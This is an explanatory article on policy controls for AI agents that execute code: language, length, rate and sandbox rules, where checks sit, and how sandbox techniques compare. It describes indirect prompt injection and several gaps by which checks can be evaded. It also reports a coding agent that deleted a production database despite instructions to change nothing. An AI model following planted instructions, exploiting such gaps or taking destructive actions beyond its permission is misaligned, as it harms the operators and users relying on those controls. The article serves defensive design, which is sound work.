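# Policy controls on code execution by AI agents: allowed languages, code length, rate limits and required sandboxes

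## How agents come to run code, and where a policy can stop them

An AI agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. One of the most useful tools lets the model run code. The model writes a short program, and other software runs it and returns the output for the model to use in its next step. Often nobody reads the program before it runs. An organisation that deploys such an agent can add a policy layer, which is software that checks each request to run code against written rules before allowing it. The rules typically cover which agents may run code, which programming languages they may use, how long the code may be, how often they may run it, and what kind of sandbox it must run in. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions the code can reach.

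Language models came to write code for themselves because they are good at proposing the steps of a calculation but bad at carrying them out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early work in which a model wrote its reasoning as a program and an ordinary interpreter computed the answer. This was more reliable than arithmetic in prose. Robotics researchers used generated programs to control machines, and coding agents now write and run tests, temporary tools and whole workflows in real software projects.

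Coding agents routinely run code to find out whether it works. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, warns that these agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. It puts indirect prompt injection first among the threats. In this attack, an adversary plants instructions in a repository, a file or a tool's reply, and the model may follow them when it reads them. A policy on code execution has to work against such attacks as well as in the more ordinary case where the model makes a mistake.

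### From the model's output to a running process

Suppose a company gives a data-analysis agent a folder of sales records and asks for a chart of monthly totals. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a code-running tool and contains 1,200 characters of Python. The code has no effect outside the model until other software, called the harness, turns the text into a process. The harness passes on the model's tool calls and returns the results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same distinction between the model, which proposes an action, and the harness, which sets the conditions under which the proposal changes anything. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still run in a harness that grants credentials too broadly.

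Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, publish the loop of one such harness in enough detail to follow. The harness assembles a context from the user's request, the session's state and the list of tools, and calls the model. If the reply contains no tool call, it is the final answer and the loop ends. Otherwise the harness converts each call into a standard record with an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the capability behind that name, and some metadata. A malformed call goes back to the model with an error message. For every other call, a decision function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force, and returns one of three outcomes:

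D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Under "allow", the call runs. Under "deny", the model receives a denial message and can try something else. "Ask", which Agentao labels PROMPT, holds the call until a person confirms or cancels it. The harness records the decision before a tool starts, then records when the run starts and ends, so that someone can later match each effect to the decision that allowed it. It then cleans up the output, adds it to the context and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of rounds.

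To control code execution, the policy layer needs an execution request, which is the agent's request to run a piece of code, along with the agent's identity, the declared language, the code text and the sandbox. Some of these facts are more reliable than others. The policy layer can count the characters in the code, but it relies on the model or the harness to label the language. The agent's identity is only as reliable as the method used to establish it. The request gives only the sandbox's name, which does not prove that the sandbox exists when the code starts.

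If the decision is "allow", the harness starts a process inside the sandbox. The process loads the Python interpreter, which runs the 1,200 characters of code. Whenever the code needs a file or a network connection, the interpreter makes a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). The code may also start other programs, which make their own system calls. When the work ends, the harness collects the chart and any printed output for the model.

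### Five places for a check

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt. An operator writes "use only Python and SQL" into the model's instructions, and many software projects do the same in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,116 statements from such files in 64 popular projects and classed 64% of them as policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. But a prompt can't enforce a rule by itself, because models usually but don't always follow instructions, and injected text can lead them to disobey. Jin and colleagues therefore use prompts as guidance and never as a security boundary.

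The same survey of instruction files found that software could in principle observe compliance with 83% of the policies, but only 26.4% of those observable policies specify every command, path and pattern that a check would need. The rest depend on the project ("the full test suite") or the task ("without approval"). Limits on language, code length, rate and sandbox are easier to turn into fixed rules because each is complete as written.

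A check in the harness runs after the model has produced a call and before anything executes. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes two such systems. AgentSpec gives operators a small language for writing a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent deterministically compares the name and arguments of every tool call with symbolic rules. The harness has the full text of the code and a good deal of context about the task, but its check does not cover what the program does once it is running. If the sales program starts a second program, there is no new tool call, so the check does not run again. NVIDIA gives this as the reason application-level controls are insufficient. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a script that the agent wrote earlier and that contains a commit to the code repository.

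Some designs move the check to a gateway, a separate server that calls pass through on their way to tools or to the service that runs code. A gateway can also keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, cite MiniScope, which forwards an agent's requests without exposing reusable credentials to it. However, gateways can lack context. A gateway receives a request and a credential, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that it may have no information about the user's task or about whether untrusted text prompted the call.

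The interpreter can block an operation when the program reaches it, but how much this helps depends on the language. A database engine can check whether the account that sent an SQL query has permission to use each table in it, but a standard Python interpreter opens any file or connection that the operating system allows.

The remaining place to enforce a policy is the operating system kernel, which handles every file access and connection, whatever language the program is in and however many other programs it has started. *ClawLess* (2026) uses BPF, a facility for running small checking programs inside the Linux kernel, to intercept each system call from the agent and compare it with the agent's permissions. Much of the work is in mapping system calls to permissions, because Linux has pairs of calls that do nearly the same thing, such as open and openat, and the permission some calls need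 depends on their arguments.

ActPlane also works in the kernel. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and kernel compilation, a heavy job, by up to 8.4%. On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from their own study of instruction files, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives, including prompt filters and pattern matching on tool calls. The size of the gap needs some caution since they built the benchmark themselves, but an advantage is plausible because a kernel check still applies to programs that other programs start.

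The kernel has no information about the purpose of a command. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop a command that would erase a disk, but it cannot determine whether the user's task covers sending a particular email. An ordinary kernel denial also returns only an error code to the program, so the model gets no explanation of which rule it broke. Surapani and colleagues count six places to put a check, because they split the harness into three layers and include the service that owns the data. They find that checks closer to the model have more context but less authority than checks closer to the resource, and they therefore recommend checks at several layers.

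A check can also observe without blocking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which a system watches a request and evaluates the rules, from enforcement, in which it blocks, changes or reverses the action. A rate limit needs both, because the system has to count the requests it allows in order to block those over the limit.

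### The reference monitor and deny by default

The theory behind these checks dates from the early 1970s. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but were no help against a user with a legitimate account and a hostile program. Anderson (1972) concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the defence had to be in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of what the user behind that program may do. An agent that runs generated code closely resembles this malicious user. The main difference is that any malice usually comes from whoever planted the text the agent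 read.

Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that it run every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold. The study applied these conditions to a mainframe of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was the right kind of check. However, the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

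The same conditions apply to each place where a policy can check an agent's code. A prompt doesn't meet them, because text that the model reads later can override it. A harness check can be small, but its resistance to tampering depends on where its settings are stored. NVIDIA notes that some coding tools keep their lists of allowed and forbidden commands in the workspace that the agent edits, and says writes to such files should be blocked even if the user would approve them. The second condition is harder for a harness to meet, because a program it allows can start others that it doesn't check. A kernel check does better on that condition but worse on size, because it relies on the whole kernel around it. Zheng and colleagues' guarantees don't cover a compromised kernel.

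*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adapts Anderson's idea to agents. Its monitor keeps a state s, which holds the information from earlier calls that the policy depends on. When the agent issues a tool call t, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). A policy function Π then maps s′ to Allow or Block. If the result is Block, the monitor discards s′, keeps s, and returns structured feedback so that the agent can recover. Rate limits require this state because a single request doesn't contain the number of requests that came before it.

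Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, on a page that Levchenko reprints in *Principles* (2017), the slides for a university course on computer security. Complete mediation, the principle closest to Anderson's second condition, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any shortcut that relies on the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. NVIDIA likewise rejects "allow-once / run-many" approvals for actions that break the sandbox's isolation. Zhou and Zhang explain that agents make complete mediation harder to achieve because one action can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, well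 beyond the point of the first check.

Deny by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may never be noticed in normal use. An allow-list of languages applies this principle by blocking any language the operator forgot to consider.

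Current practice is less strict than Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should be denied by default. Agentao first refuses malformed calls and unknown tools. It then applies its fixed safety denials, a read-only mode and the denials for the current run. These denials come before the host's and the mode's rules so that no broader permission can override them. Among those rules, the first match decides. If a known tool matches no rule and has no confirmation flag, Agentao allows the call.

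The "ask" outcome has a precedent in the same paper's glossary, where Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, so that human judgement can play a part. Agents can produce so many approval requests that people start to approve them without reading. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose asking only about decisions that matter, and showing the reviewer the operation, its target, its arguments and the sources that influenced it.

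### An invented policy and five requests

The following policy is invented. It covers the data-analysis agent from the sales example, and it denies every other agent.

- **Language:** Python or SQL.
- **Length:** at most 8,000 characters of code per request.
- **Rate:** a token bucket that holds 5 tokens and refills at 10 a minute. Each admitted request spends one token, so the agent can send five requests at once and then one every six seconds.
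- **Sandbox:** a profile named "closed workspace", with no network and with writes only in the agent's workspace folder.

The policy layer allows a request that satisfies all four rules and denies any other; it never returns "ask". A denied request uses no rate-limit token, consistent with a monitor that discards the projected state after blocking an action. If the policy layer cannot complete a check or the sandbox fails to start, the code does not run, which is called failing closed. The policy file is outside the workspace, where the agent cannot write.

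| Request | Language | Characters | Tokens available | Sandbox profile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chart monthly sales | Python | 1,200 | 5 | closed workspace | allow |
| B: count the rows in a file | Bash | 90 | 5 | closed workspace | deny (language) |
| C: clean and merge twelve tables | Python | 11,400 | 5 | closed workspace | deny (length) |
| D: total sales by region | SQL | 300 | less than 1 | closed workspace | deny (rate) |
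| E: fetch exchange rates | Python | 700 | 5 | network access | deny (sandbox) |

Request A passes, the bucket drops to four tokens, and the program draws its chart. Request B is a harmless one-line Bash command, but Bash is not on the list of allowed languages. A few lines of Python would do the same job. Request C is long because its task needs a lot of code. Request D arrives in the same second as five requests that the policy layer has already admitted, and it would pass unchanged six seconds later. Request E names a profile with network access because it needs exchange rates from another company's server. An operator who expects such requests could change that outcome from "deny" to "ask".

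All four denials blocked legitimate work, so they are false blocks. A harmful program can also pass. Sixty characters of Python that overwrite the sales records would satisfy every rule if the records are in the workspace, where the sandbox permits writes. The language, length and rate rules do not restrict what the code does. The sandbox rule does, but it is applied at two separate points. The policy layer checks the name of the sandbox profile, and the operating system has to enforce the restrictions in that profile.

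Designers disagree about which of these controls to rely on most. Some favour fixed rules, like those AgentSpec and Progent apply, which produce a definite decision before anything runs. Others rely on the sandbox. NVIDIA comes close to this view, arguing that operating-system restrictions should make blocks on individual commands redundant, though still useful if the sandbox is misconfigured. A third group would restrict the language. This idea goes back to Anderson, who thought a secure query system was feasible on existing machines if its users could not do general programming, because the query interpreter could then serve as the reference monitor. A fourth group would have a human or machine reviewer judge what each program would do before it runs. These groups disagree on whether a program's language and length indicate how dangerous it is, whether a rate limit can follow one agent,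 and whether the sandbox named in a request is really there when the code starts. They also disagree on how well each control withstands evasion, meaning any way of getting a forbidden effect without triggering a denial, and on how much useful work an organisation should give up to use it.

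## The case for fixed rules checked before code runs

The argument for fixed rules starts from the unpredictability of language models. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post on the Amazon Web Services security blog, argues that nobody can guarantee a model's decisions in advance. A designer should therefore treat the model as untrusted and apply the rules at the point where the harness invokes a tool. A rule applied there holds whatever the model has read, including planted instructions.

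The invented sales policy allows only Python and SQL. The agent might ask to run Bash because it misread the task, or because an attacker hid an instruction in a spreadsheet. In both cases, the policy layer compares the requested language with the two allowed ones and denies the request. An auditor can read the rule without knowing anything about the model, and the rule still applies after the operator replaces the model.

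AWS argues that the alternatives to fixed rules all have drawbacks. Hard-coding the workflow removes the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Relying on human approval gives up the agent's autonomy and tires the approvers. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than prompts, but they end up scattered across many services and are hard to audit. Microsoft makes a similar argument in announcing its Agent Control Specification, a common format for agent policies. It says security teams have no single place to write or audit rules that are spread across prompts, application code and framework settings.

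Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, separates hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and carries no guarantee. Some policies, such as a ban on flattery, can only be enforced softly because no deterministic test exists. Hard enforcement is possible for database access, yet many developers just write the restriction into a prompt, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, trace what appears to be the same incident, involving the Replit Agent in July 2025, to a sandbox that gave a development task write access to production. The two explanations are compatible, since either an access rule outside the model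 or a narrower sandbox could have stopped the deletion.

How well hard enforcement works for code execution depends on how operators can write the rules and on the source of the facts those rules use.

### Cedar and the AgentCore gateway

AWS's product for running agents, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, puts a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy to the gateway, it blocks every tool call that no rule permits. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. A Cedar policy opens with "permit" or "forbid", then names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource. Conditions follow under "when", and exceptions under "unless". A rule for the sales agent could look like this, with an invented tool and invented argument names:

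```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RunCode",
  resource
)
when {
  ["python", "sql"].contains(context.input.language) &&
  context.input.codeLength <= 8000
};
```

The gateway would deny a Bash request because no policy permits it. An operator can trust some facts in such a rule more than others. In AWS's example, a shop's rule on bulk discounts uses the customer's tier and the order size. The tier comes from the signed-in user's identity token, which the model can't alter, but the order size comes from the model's tool call. In the rule above, the language and code length would also come from the model, unless another component measured the code and supplied the figure.

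Cedar has no loops or stateful operations, so every evaluation finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input. Because it keeps no state, a Cedar policy can't count requests, so a rate limit needs another component to do the counting.

The restriction also lets software prove properties of the rules. The Cedar Analysis tool turns each policy into a mathematical formula and looks for mistakes that people easily miss. One of AWS's example policies requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, so it can never permit anything. Another accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it permits everything.

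The tool also compares an old set of policies with a new one. In AWS's example, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor adds a condition that limits the block to orders above 200 units. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive" because it allows an order for 73 limited-edition units that the old rule blocked, even though the extra condition looks like a tightening. An operator could run the same comparison on a code-execution policy before changing its list of allowed languages.

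The gateway also applies the policies when the agent requests the list of tools. It leaves out any tool the policies would always deny, so the model doesn't learn about that tool from the list.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* compares running agents to running untrusted programs on a shared computer, a problem that operating systems addressed decades ago with kernels and process isolation. The toolkit's Agent OS component intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against rules before they run.

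Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated 16 May, defines what a rule contains. Each rule has a name, one condition, an action and a priority. The condition compares one field of the request with one value, using one of nine operators such as "equals", "greater than" or "is in this list". The engine sorts the rules by priority, and the first one that matches decides. The sales policy, without its rate limit, could look like this:

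```
rules:
  - name: other-agents
    condition: {field: agent_id, operator: ne, value: sales-analyst}
    action: deny
    priority: 100
  - name: too-long
    condition: {field: code_length, operator: gt, value: 8000}
    action: deny
    priority: 90
  - name: wrong-sandbox
    condition: {field: sandbox_profile, operator: ne, value: closed-workspace}
    action: deny
    priority: 80
  - name: permitted-languages
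    condition: {field: language, operator: in, value: [python, sql]}
    action: allow
    priority: 10
defaults:
  action: deny
```

The 11,400-character program from the earlier table matches "too-long", so the engine denies it. The Bash command matches no rule, so the engine applies the policy's default, which is also "deny". The policy writer had to set that default because the specification's default is "allow".

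The schema defines no fields for language, code length or sandbox profile, but a rule can test any field the harness supplies, as the example does. If a field is missing, the specification requires a condition that tests it to count as false. A request without a code length therefore doesn't trigger "too-long", and the engine allows it if its language is Python. Similarly, a request that names no sandbox profile doesn't trigger "wrong-sandbox". An operator who relies on deny rules has to make the harness reject incomplete requests first.

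The toolkit's tutorial, Microsoft's *Policy Engine*, shows that this is a practical concern. One component uses an incoming message to build the facts that the rules check: the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming flag and a message count. These don't include a tool name, so a rule against the code-running tool would not match at that step. A separate component checks tool names against lists.

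The tutorial also prints a sample policy called "strict", meant for production. It blocks two tools by name, one that executes code and one that opens a shell, and its default is "deny". But it also has a low-priority "audit" rule that matches every call with a tool name, and in this schema "audit" means "permit and log". The first matching rule decides, so a call to any other tool goes ahead if it stays within the policy's limits on tokens, calls and confidence, and the default denial never applies to it. A reader could easily mistake the policy for an allow-list, even though nothing in it is obscure. mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a technical post on Microsoft's community site, warns that operators must review and customise the sample rules before using them in production. The example is also a fair argument for the kind of automated analysis that Cedar permits.

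The specification also warns that a compromised agent could change the facts in a request if the component that supplies them runs in the same process as the agent. For high-security uses, it recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the fields.

Agent OS supplements its written rules with a classifier, which is less rigid. According to mosiddi, the classifier is meant to recognise dangerous goals however the agent phrases them, and the engine can then block the action, send it for approval or lower the agent's trust level. The classifier may catch dangers that the rules don't cover, but the case for fixed rules doesn't extend to it, because an auditor can't work out its verdicts in advance as they can with a written condition. InfoQ (2026), in a report on Microsoft's cloud sandboxes, describes another add-on that scans the structure of a code snippet and checks a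 list of allowed tools before the snippet runs. The sandbox also enforces its own list of allowed network hosts, so a call to any other host fails even if the code passed the first check.

### Three sets of fields compared

Waxell's *Code Execution Policy*, the documentation for a commercial governance product, describes a type of policy for generated code. By default, the policy allows Python, JavaScript and SQL, forbids installing packages, and blocks a few commands and folders. The product checks each program just before it runs, when the product's software library records the intended execution. The library can intercept calls that start another program, but the developer has to switch that feature on.

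Agentao, the harness whose decision function the previous section set out, has no fixed list of fields. Jin and colleagues define a rule as

r = ⟨q_n, q_a, q_s, o⟩

where q_n is a test on the tool's name, q_a a test on its arguments, q_s a test on the current state, and o one of the three outcomes. The rule matches only if all three tests succeed. One Agentao rule can therefore require Python, fewer than 8,000 characters and a free place in the quota, whereas a single Agent OS rule holds only one condition. Somebody still has to write the three tests.

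| | Waxell | Agent Governance Toolkit | Agentao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may run code | a list of agents; an empty list means all | a rule can test the agent's identifier | no separate field; the host sets the rules |
| Languages | allowed list and blocked list | no field | no field; a rule can test arguments |
| Code length | no field | no field; caps tokens per request | no field; a rule can test arguments |
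| Quotas | 30 seconds and 1,024 KB of output per execution | 10 tool calls per request, 10 executions at once | a cap on rounds; a rule can test state |
| Sandbox | required by default | optional resource settings, which the rule engine ignores | optional, in a separate subsystem |
| Approval | one switch for every execution | one switch for tool calls | the "ask" outcome |
| Warn or block | either | deny, or permit and log | deny, ask or allow |

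The numbers in the table are default settings. Only Waxell has a built-in field for languages, and it matches them by exact label. None of the three has a built-in field for code length. The toolkit's token cap does not measure code length, because it applies to a request and not to the program inside it. Waxell's sandbox field is weaker than its name suggests, since the documentation says a missing sandbox results in a warning.

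The approval switches also differ. In Waxell, a person's approval is an extra check, and a blocked command stays blocked even if the reviewer accepts it. In the toolkit's default interceptor, turning on human approval makes the check deny the call, so the approval has to happen elsewhere. The toolkit's code sample in mosiddi's post shows a fuller version, in which deletions need two approvals within 30 minutes. The sample also caps the agent at 100 calls a minute, the closest of these examples to a true rate limit.

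Other schemas cover other parts of the list. AI Agent Assembly's *Policy Reference* has an hourly call limit for each tool and an expression that triggers human approval. AIP, another policy format, has top-level fields for tools, methods and protected paths, but none for language or code length.

Waxell's policy type, the toolkit and Agentao each lack a ready-made field for at least one of the four limits in the invented policy. The two general-purpose designs can express the missing limits if the harness measures the code's length and counts the runs. Waxell's separate "safety" policies cap an agent's total steps and tool calls, which partly makes up for the missing quotas but doesn't limit code length.

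People who write rules can't foresee every legitimate request. Waxell's "warn" setting addresses this by letting the code run and logging the violation. The documentation advises operators to start with warnings, see what their agents do, adjust the rules, and then switch to blocking. In its example of an overly broad rule, blocking "rm", which deletes files, would also block any command containing the word "format", because the product looks for blocked text anywhere in a command.

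### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

A common objection to fixed rules is that the danger of an action depends on what came before it. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a credential for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary, but the same credential is dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the credential permits access to the resource.

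The Agent Control Specification lets fixed rules depend on what has already happened in an agent's run. It defines eight points in the run at which a policy can apply, including just before and just after a tool call. At each point, the harness gives the policy a snapshot that can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals. The policy returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". The check is still deterministic because the same snapshot always produces the same decision. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists the format, which is still in public preview, as the policy layer for version 5.0 of the toolkit.

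This answers the objection only for facts included in the snapshot. If the harness doesn't record that the agent opened a confidential file, the snapshot will omit that fact and the policy will permit the message. Much of the work therefore shifts from writing rules to collecting the facts they depend on.

Some questions can't be answered even with full records. Wang and colleagues ask whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project folder. The answer depends on how the user works, and checking the command against a list of forbidden operations doesn't provide it. A rule can still restrict deletion to one folder or refer the question to a person.

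### Which rule wins

Two sensible rules can conflict over the same request. In Cedar, "forbid" always overrides "permit", regardless of the order of the rules. In an AWS example, one policy lets Gold customers claim refunds below $100, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Gold customers then get no refunds, because the prohibition covers everything the permission allowed. This outcome is safe but makes the permission useless, and Cedar Analysis flags it. An administrator who wants an exception has to write it into the prohibition.

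The Agent Governance Toolkit lets an operator choose among four strategies for handling conflicting rules. A conflict arises, for example, if an organisation-wide rule denies code execution with priority 100 and a rule for the sales agent allows it with priority 50.

| Strategy | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | any denial | deny |
| Allow overrides | any permission | allow |
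| Priority | the highest number | deny |
| Most specific | the narrowest scope | allow |

The same two rules produce a denial under two strategies and a permission under two others, so an auditor has to know the strategy as well as the rules. Under the default strategy, priority, a permission with a higher number overrides a denial with a lower one. But in another part of the same draft, a denial from any source blocks the action. Microsoft would have to reconcile these provisions before other developers could implement them consistently.

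The toolkit can merge policy files from a folder and every folder above it. A rule in a lower folder can't replace a denial of the same name from a higher one, even if it is marked as higher priority, so a careless project team can't override a company-wide ban this way. But the draft also lets a lower file opt out of inheriting any rules from above, in which case the company's denials don't apply. The ban therefore depends on controlling who can write policy files in the lower folders, and the agent itself should not be able to.

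The draft is also inconsistent about errors. It requires the engine to fail closed, including when it hits an error contacting an outside policy engine. Elsewhere, though, it applies the default action, which may be "allow", if every outside engine returns an error. Setting the default to "deny" removes the inconsistency.

Agentao's approach is simpler. It applies its fixed denials first, and extensions can make a decision stricter. Jin and colleagues let a plug-in deny a call or turn an "allow" into a request for confirmation. Waxell also favours denial when its lists overlap. A language on both the blocked and allowed lists is blocked, and when an operator sets both blocked and allowed file paths, both lists apply.

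### Who writes the rules, and what enforces them

The case for fixed rules depends on software enforcing them, which it often doesn't do. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Of the production systems, 14 let people write policies. In an appendix, they classify 14 production policy layers, sometimes several for one product, and report that five rely on the model to comply. Examples of these five include the CLAUDE.md files of Anthropic's coding agent and the rules files of the code editor Cursor.

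The figure of five deserves some caution because the appendix names four examples, and two of them, embedded skill instructions and the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin, don't appear in the table of layers. The researchers also worked from public documentation, which may omit internal controls. The broader finding doesn't depend on the exact count, because an instruction file that the model merely reads is unenforced however many products use one.

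How a rule is enforced depends partly on who writes it. End users mostly write in plain language, which only the model applies. Developers and administrators write configuration files or code, which an independent engine can enforce. Wang and colleagues conclude that users without programming skills get the weakest enforcement by default. They also classify 11 of the 14 production layers as static, with rules set before deployment. Such rules stay predictable but become outdated as the agent acquires new tools.

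Having a model draft the rules could narrow this gap, but the results so far are mixed. In one version of AgentSpec, the rule language mentioned earlier, a model generates the rules. Wang and colleagues cite a recall of 70.96% for this version, so it missed nearly three in ten of the constraints it should have produced. In the AWS system, an administrator describes in plain language which tools the agent may call, and a model translates the description into Cedar. Software then checks that the policy refers to real tools and parameters, and Cedar Analysis looks for impossible conditions and for policies that grant or deny everything. AWS reports that this process significantly improves accuracy but doesn't give a figure. A coherent policy that permits the wrong language could still pass both checks, so a person who knows what the administrator wanted has to read it.

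The integration of Microsoft's toolkit into Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, reduces the effect of an imperfect rule in another way. Besides "allow" and "deny", it has a "steer" outcome, which tells the agent what to do instead. For the harmless Bash command in the earlier table, the guidance could be to use Python.

### Standards and law

Organisations may also base their rules on outside standards. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, issued a list of ten main risks for agent applications in December 2025. Microsoft presents its toolkit as the first to address all ten, and supports the claim by matching each risk to a feature. This is Microsoft's account of its own design, and it does not replace testing. The toolkit also includes a package that grades a deployment against several frameworks, which according to mosiddi include the EU's AI Act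 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

In its launch post, Microsoft said the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

Microsoft maps the code execution risk on OWASP's list to "execution rings", which group agents by a trust score from 0 to 1,000. An agent scoring below 400 gets read-only access and may run code only in a sandbox, while one scoring 900 or more has full access and can modify policies. Each ring also limits each agent's running time, memory, processor use and request rate. All of these limits except the request rate act on the program while it runs. The mapping mentions neither a language list nor a length limit for this risk.

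## The case for relying on the sandbox

People who rely mainly on the sandbox think the facts in an execution request are too weak a basis for fixed rules. They argue that nobody can reliably tell from a program's text what it will do, so an operator should limit what any program can reach.

In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a July 2026 follow-up to its January guidance, the company's testers illustrate the difficulty with commands that run a project's tests or install a package. Coding agents need both, and a reviewer would normally approve them. But each one runs whatever code the project or package contains, so an attacker who controls that content can run anything. In another post, NVIDIA describes an internal analytics tool, much like the invented sales agent, that turned users' questions into Python and ran the result. NVIDIA calls containment "the only scalable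 solution" for such systems because it limits the damage even when input filtering fails.

Brooker, an engineer at AWS, reaches a similar conclusion in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He argues that agents are useful because they can handle cases nobody planned for, and that restricting how they reason removes some of that flexibility without giving a firm guarantee. He would instead put a deterministic layer of control, which he calls a box, around the agent.

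Brooker's box consists of an isolated environment, which runs the agent's loop and any code it generates, and a gateway, which gives the agent access to outside tools. The environment blocks network traffic to anywhere except the gateway, where Cedar policies determine which calls go through. If those policies allow one refund per order, up to the price the customer paid, the operator can calculate the most the agent could ever refund, whatever text it has read. Brooker's argument therefore supports fixed rules as well as the sandbox. The sandbox makes the rules unavoidable, since a program with an open network connection might reach the refund service without going through the gateway.

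A sandbox also gives the same protection with any model. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) accepts that the AI checks built into Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex appear to work well. But these checks rely on a model judging each action correctly, and cheaper models make more mistakes and are easier for attackers to trick. Willison was announcing sandbox tools from the company Prime Radiant, so he had a product to promote, but the argument applies equally to other sandboxes.

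A sandbox also lets the user approve a boundary once, after which the agent can work inside it without asking. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users had to approve nearly every command or let all of them run unchecked.

### What each technique isolates

The lightest sandboxes use the operating system to take permissions away from a process. On Linux, Landlock restricts which folders a process can read or write and which network ports it can use. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can block a whole type of request to the kernel. Apple's Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and combined Landlock with seccomp on Linux.

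These restrictions pass to every program that the first one starts, whatever its language, so they cover what a harness check misses.

A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. The container usually starts from an image, a prepared set of files that includes the tools the program needs. But the program still uses the host computer's kernel, as it does under Landlock or Seatbelt. NVIDIA warns that a flaw in that kernel could give code inside the sandbox control of the whole machine.

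gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. The second kernel handles the code's system calls, though some development tools run more slowly or fail because it doesn't behave exactly like Linux. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further by giving the code a full kernel of its own on simulated hardware. Firecracker is a well-known example. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and treats gVisor as an intermediate measure with possibly weaker guarantees.

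Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a new Linux sandbox and compare its start-up time with those of existing tools:

| Technique | Example | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | Sandlock | the host's | 6 ms |
| Restrictions on a process | bubblewrap, firejail | the host's | 30 ms |
| Container | Docker without administrator rights | the host's | 300 ms |
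| User-space kernel | gVisor | a second kernel, running on the host's | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine | Firecracker | its own | 100 ms |

Wang and Zheng describe how they measured Sandlock and Docker but give no method for the other tools, so the other tools' figures are only a rough guide. Even so, stronger isolation isn't always slower, since Firecracker starts faster than Docker in this comparison.

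NVIDIA considers the overhead of virtualisation modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Wang and Zheng reply that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would take nine seconds in total, while Sandlock would take about a fifth of a second.

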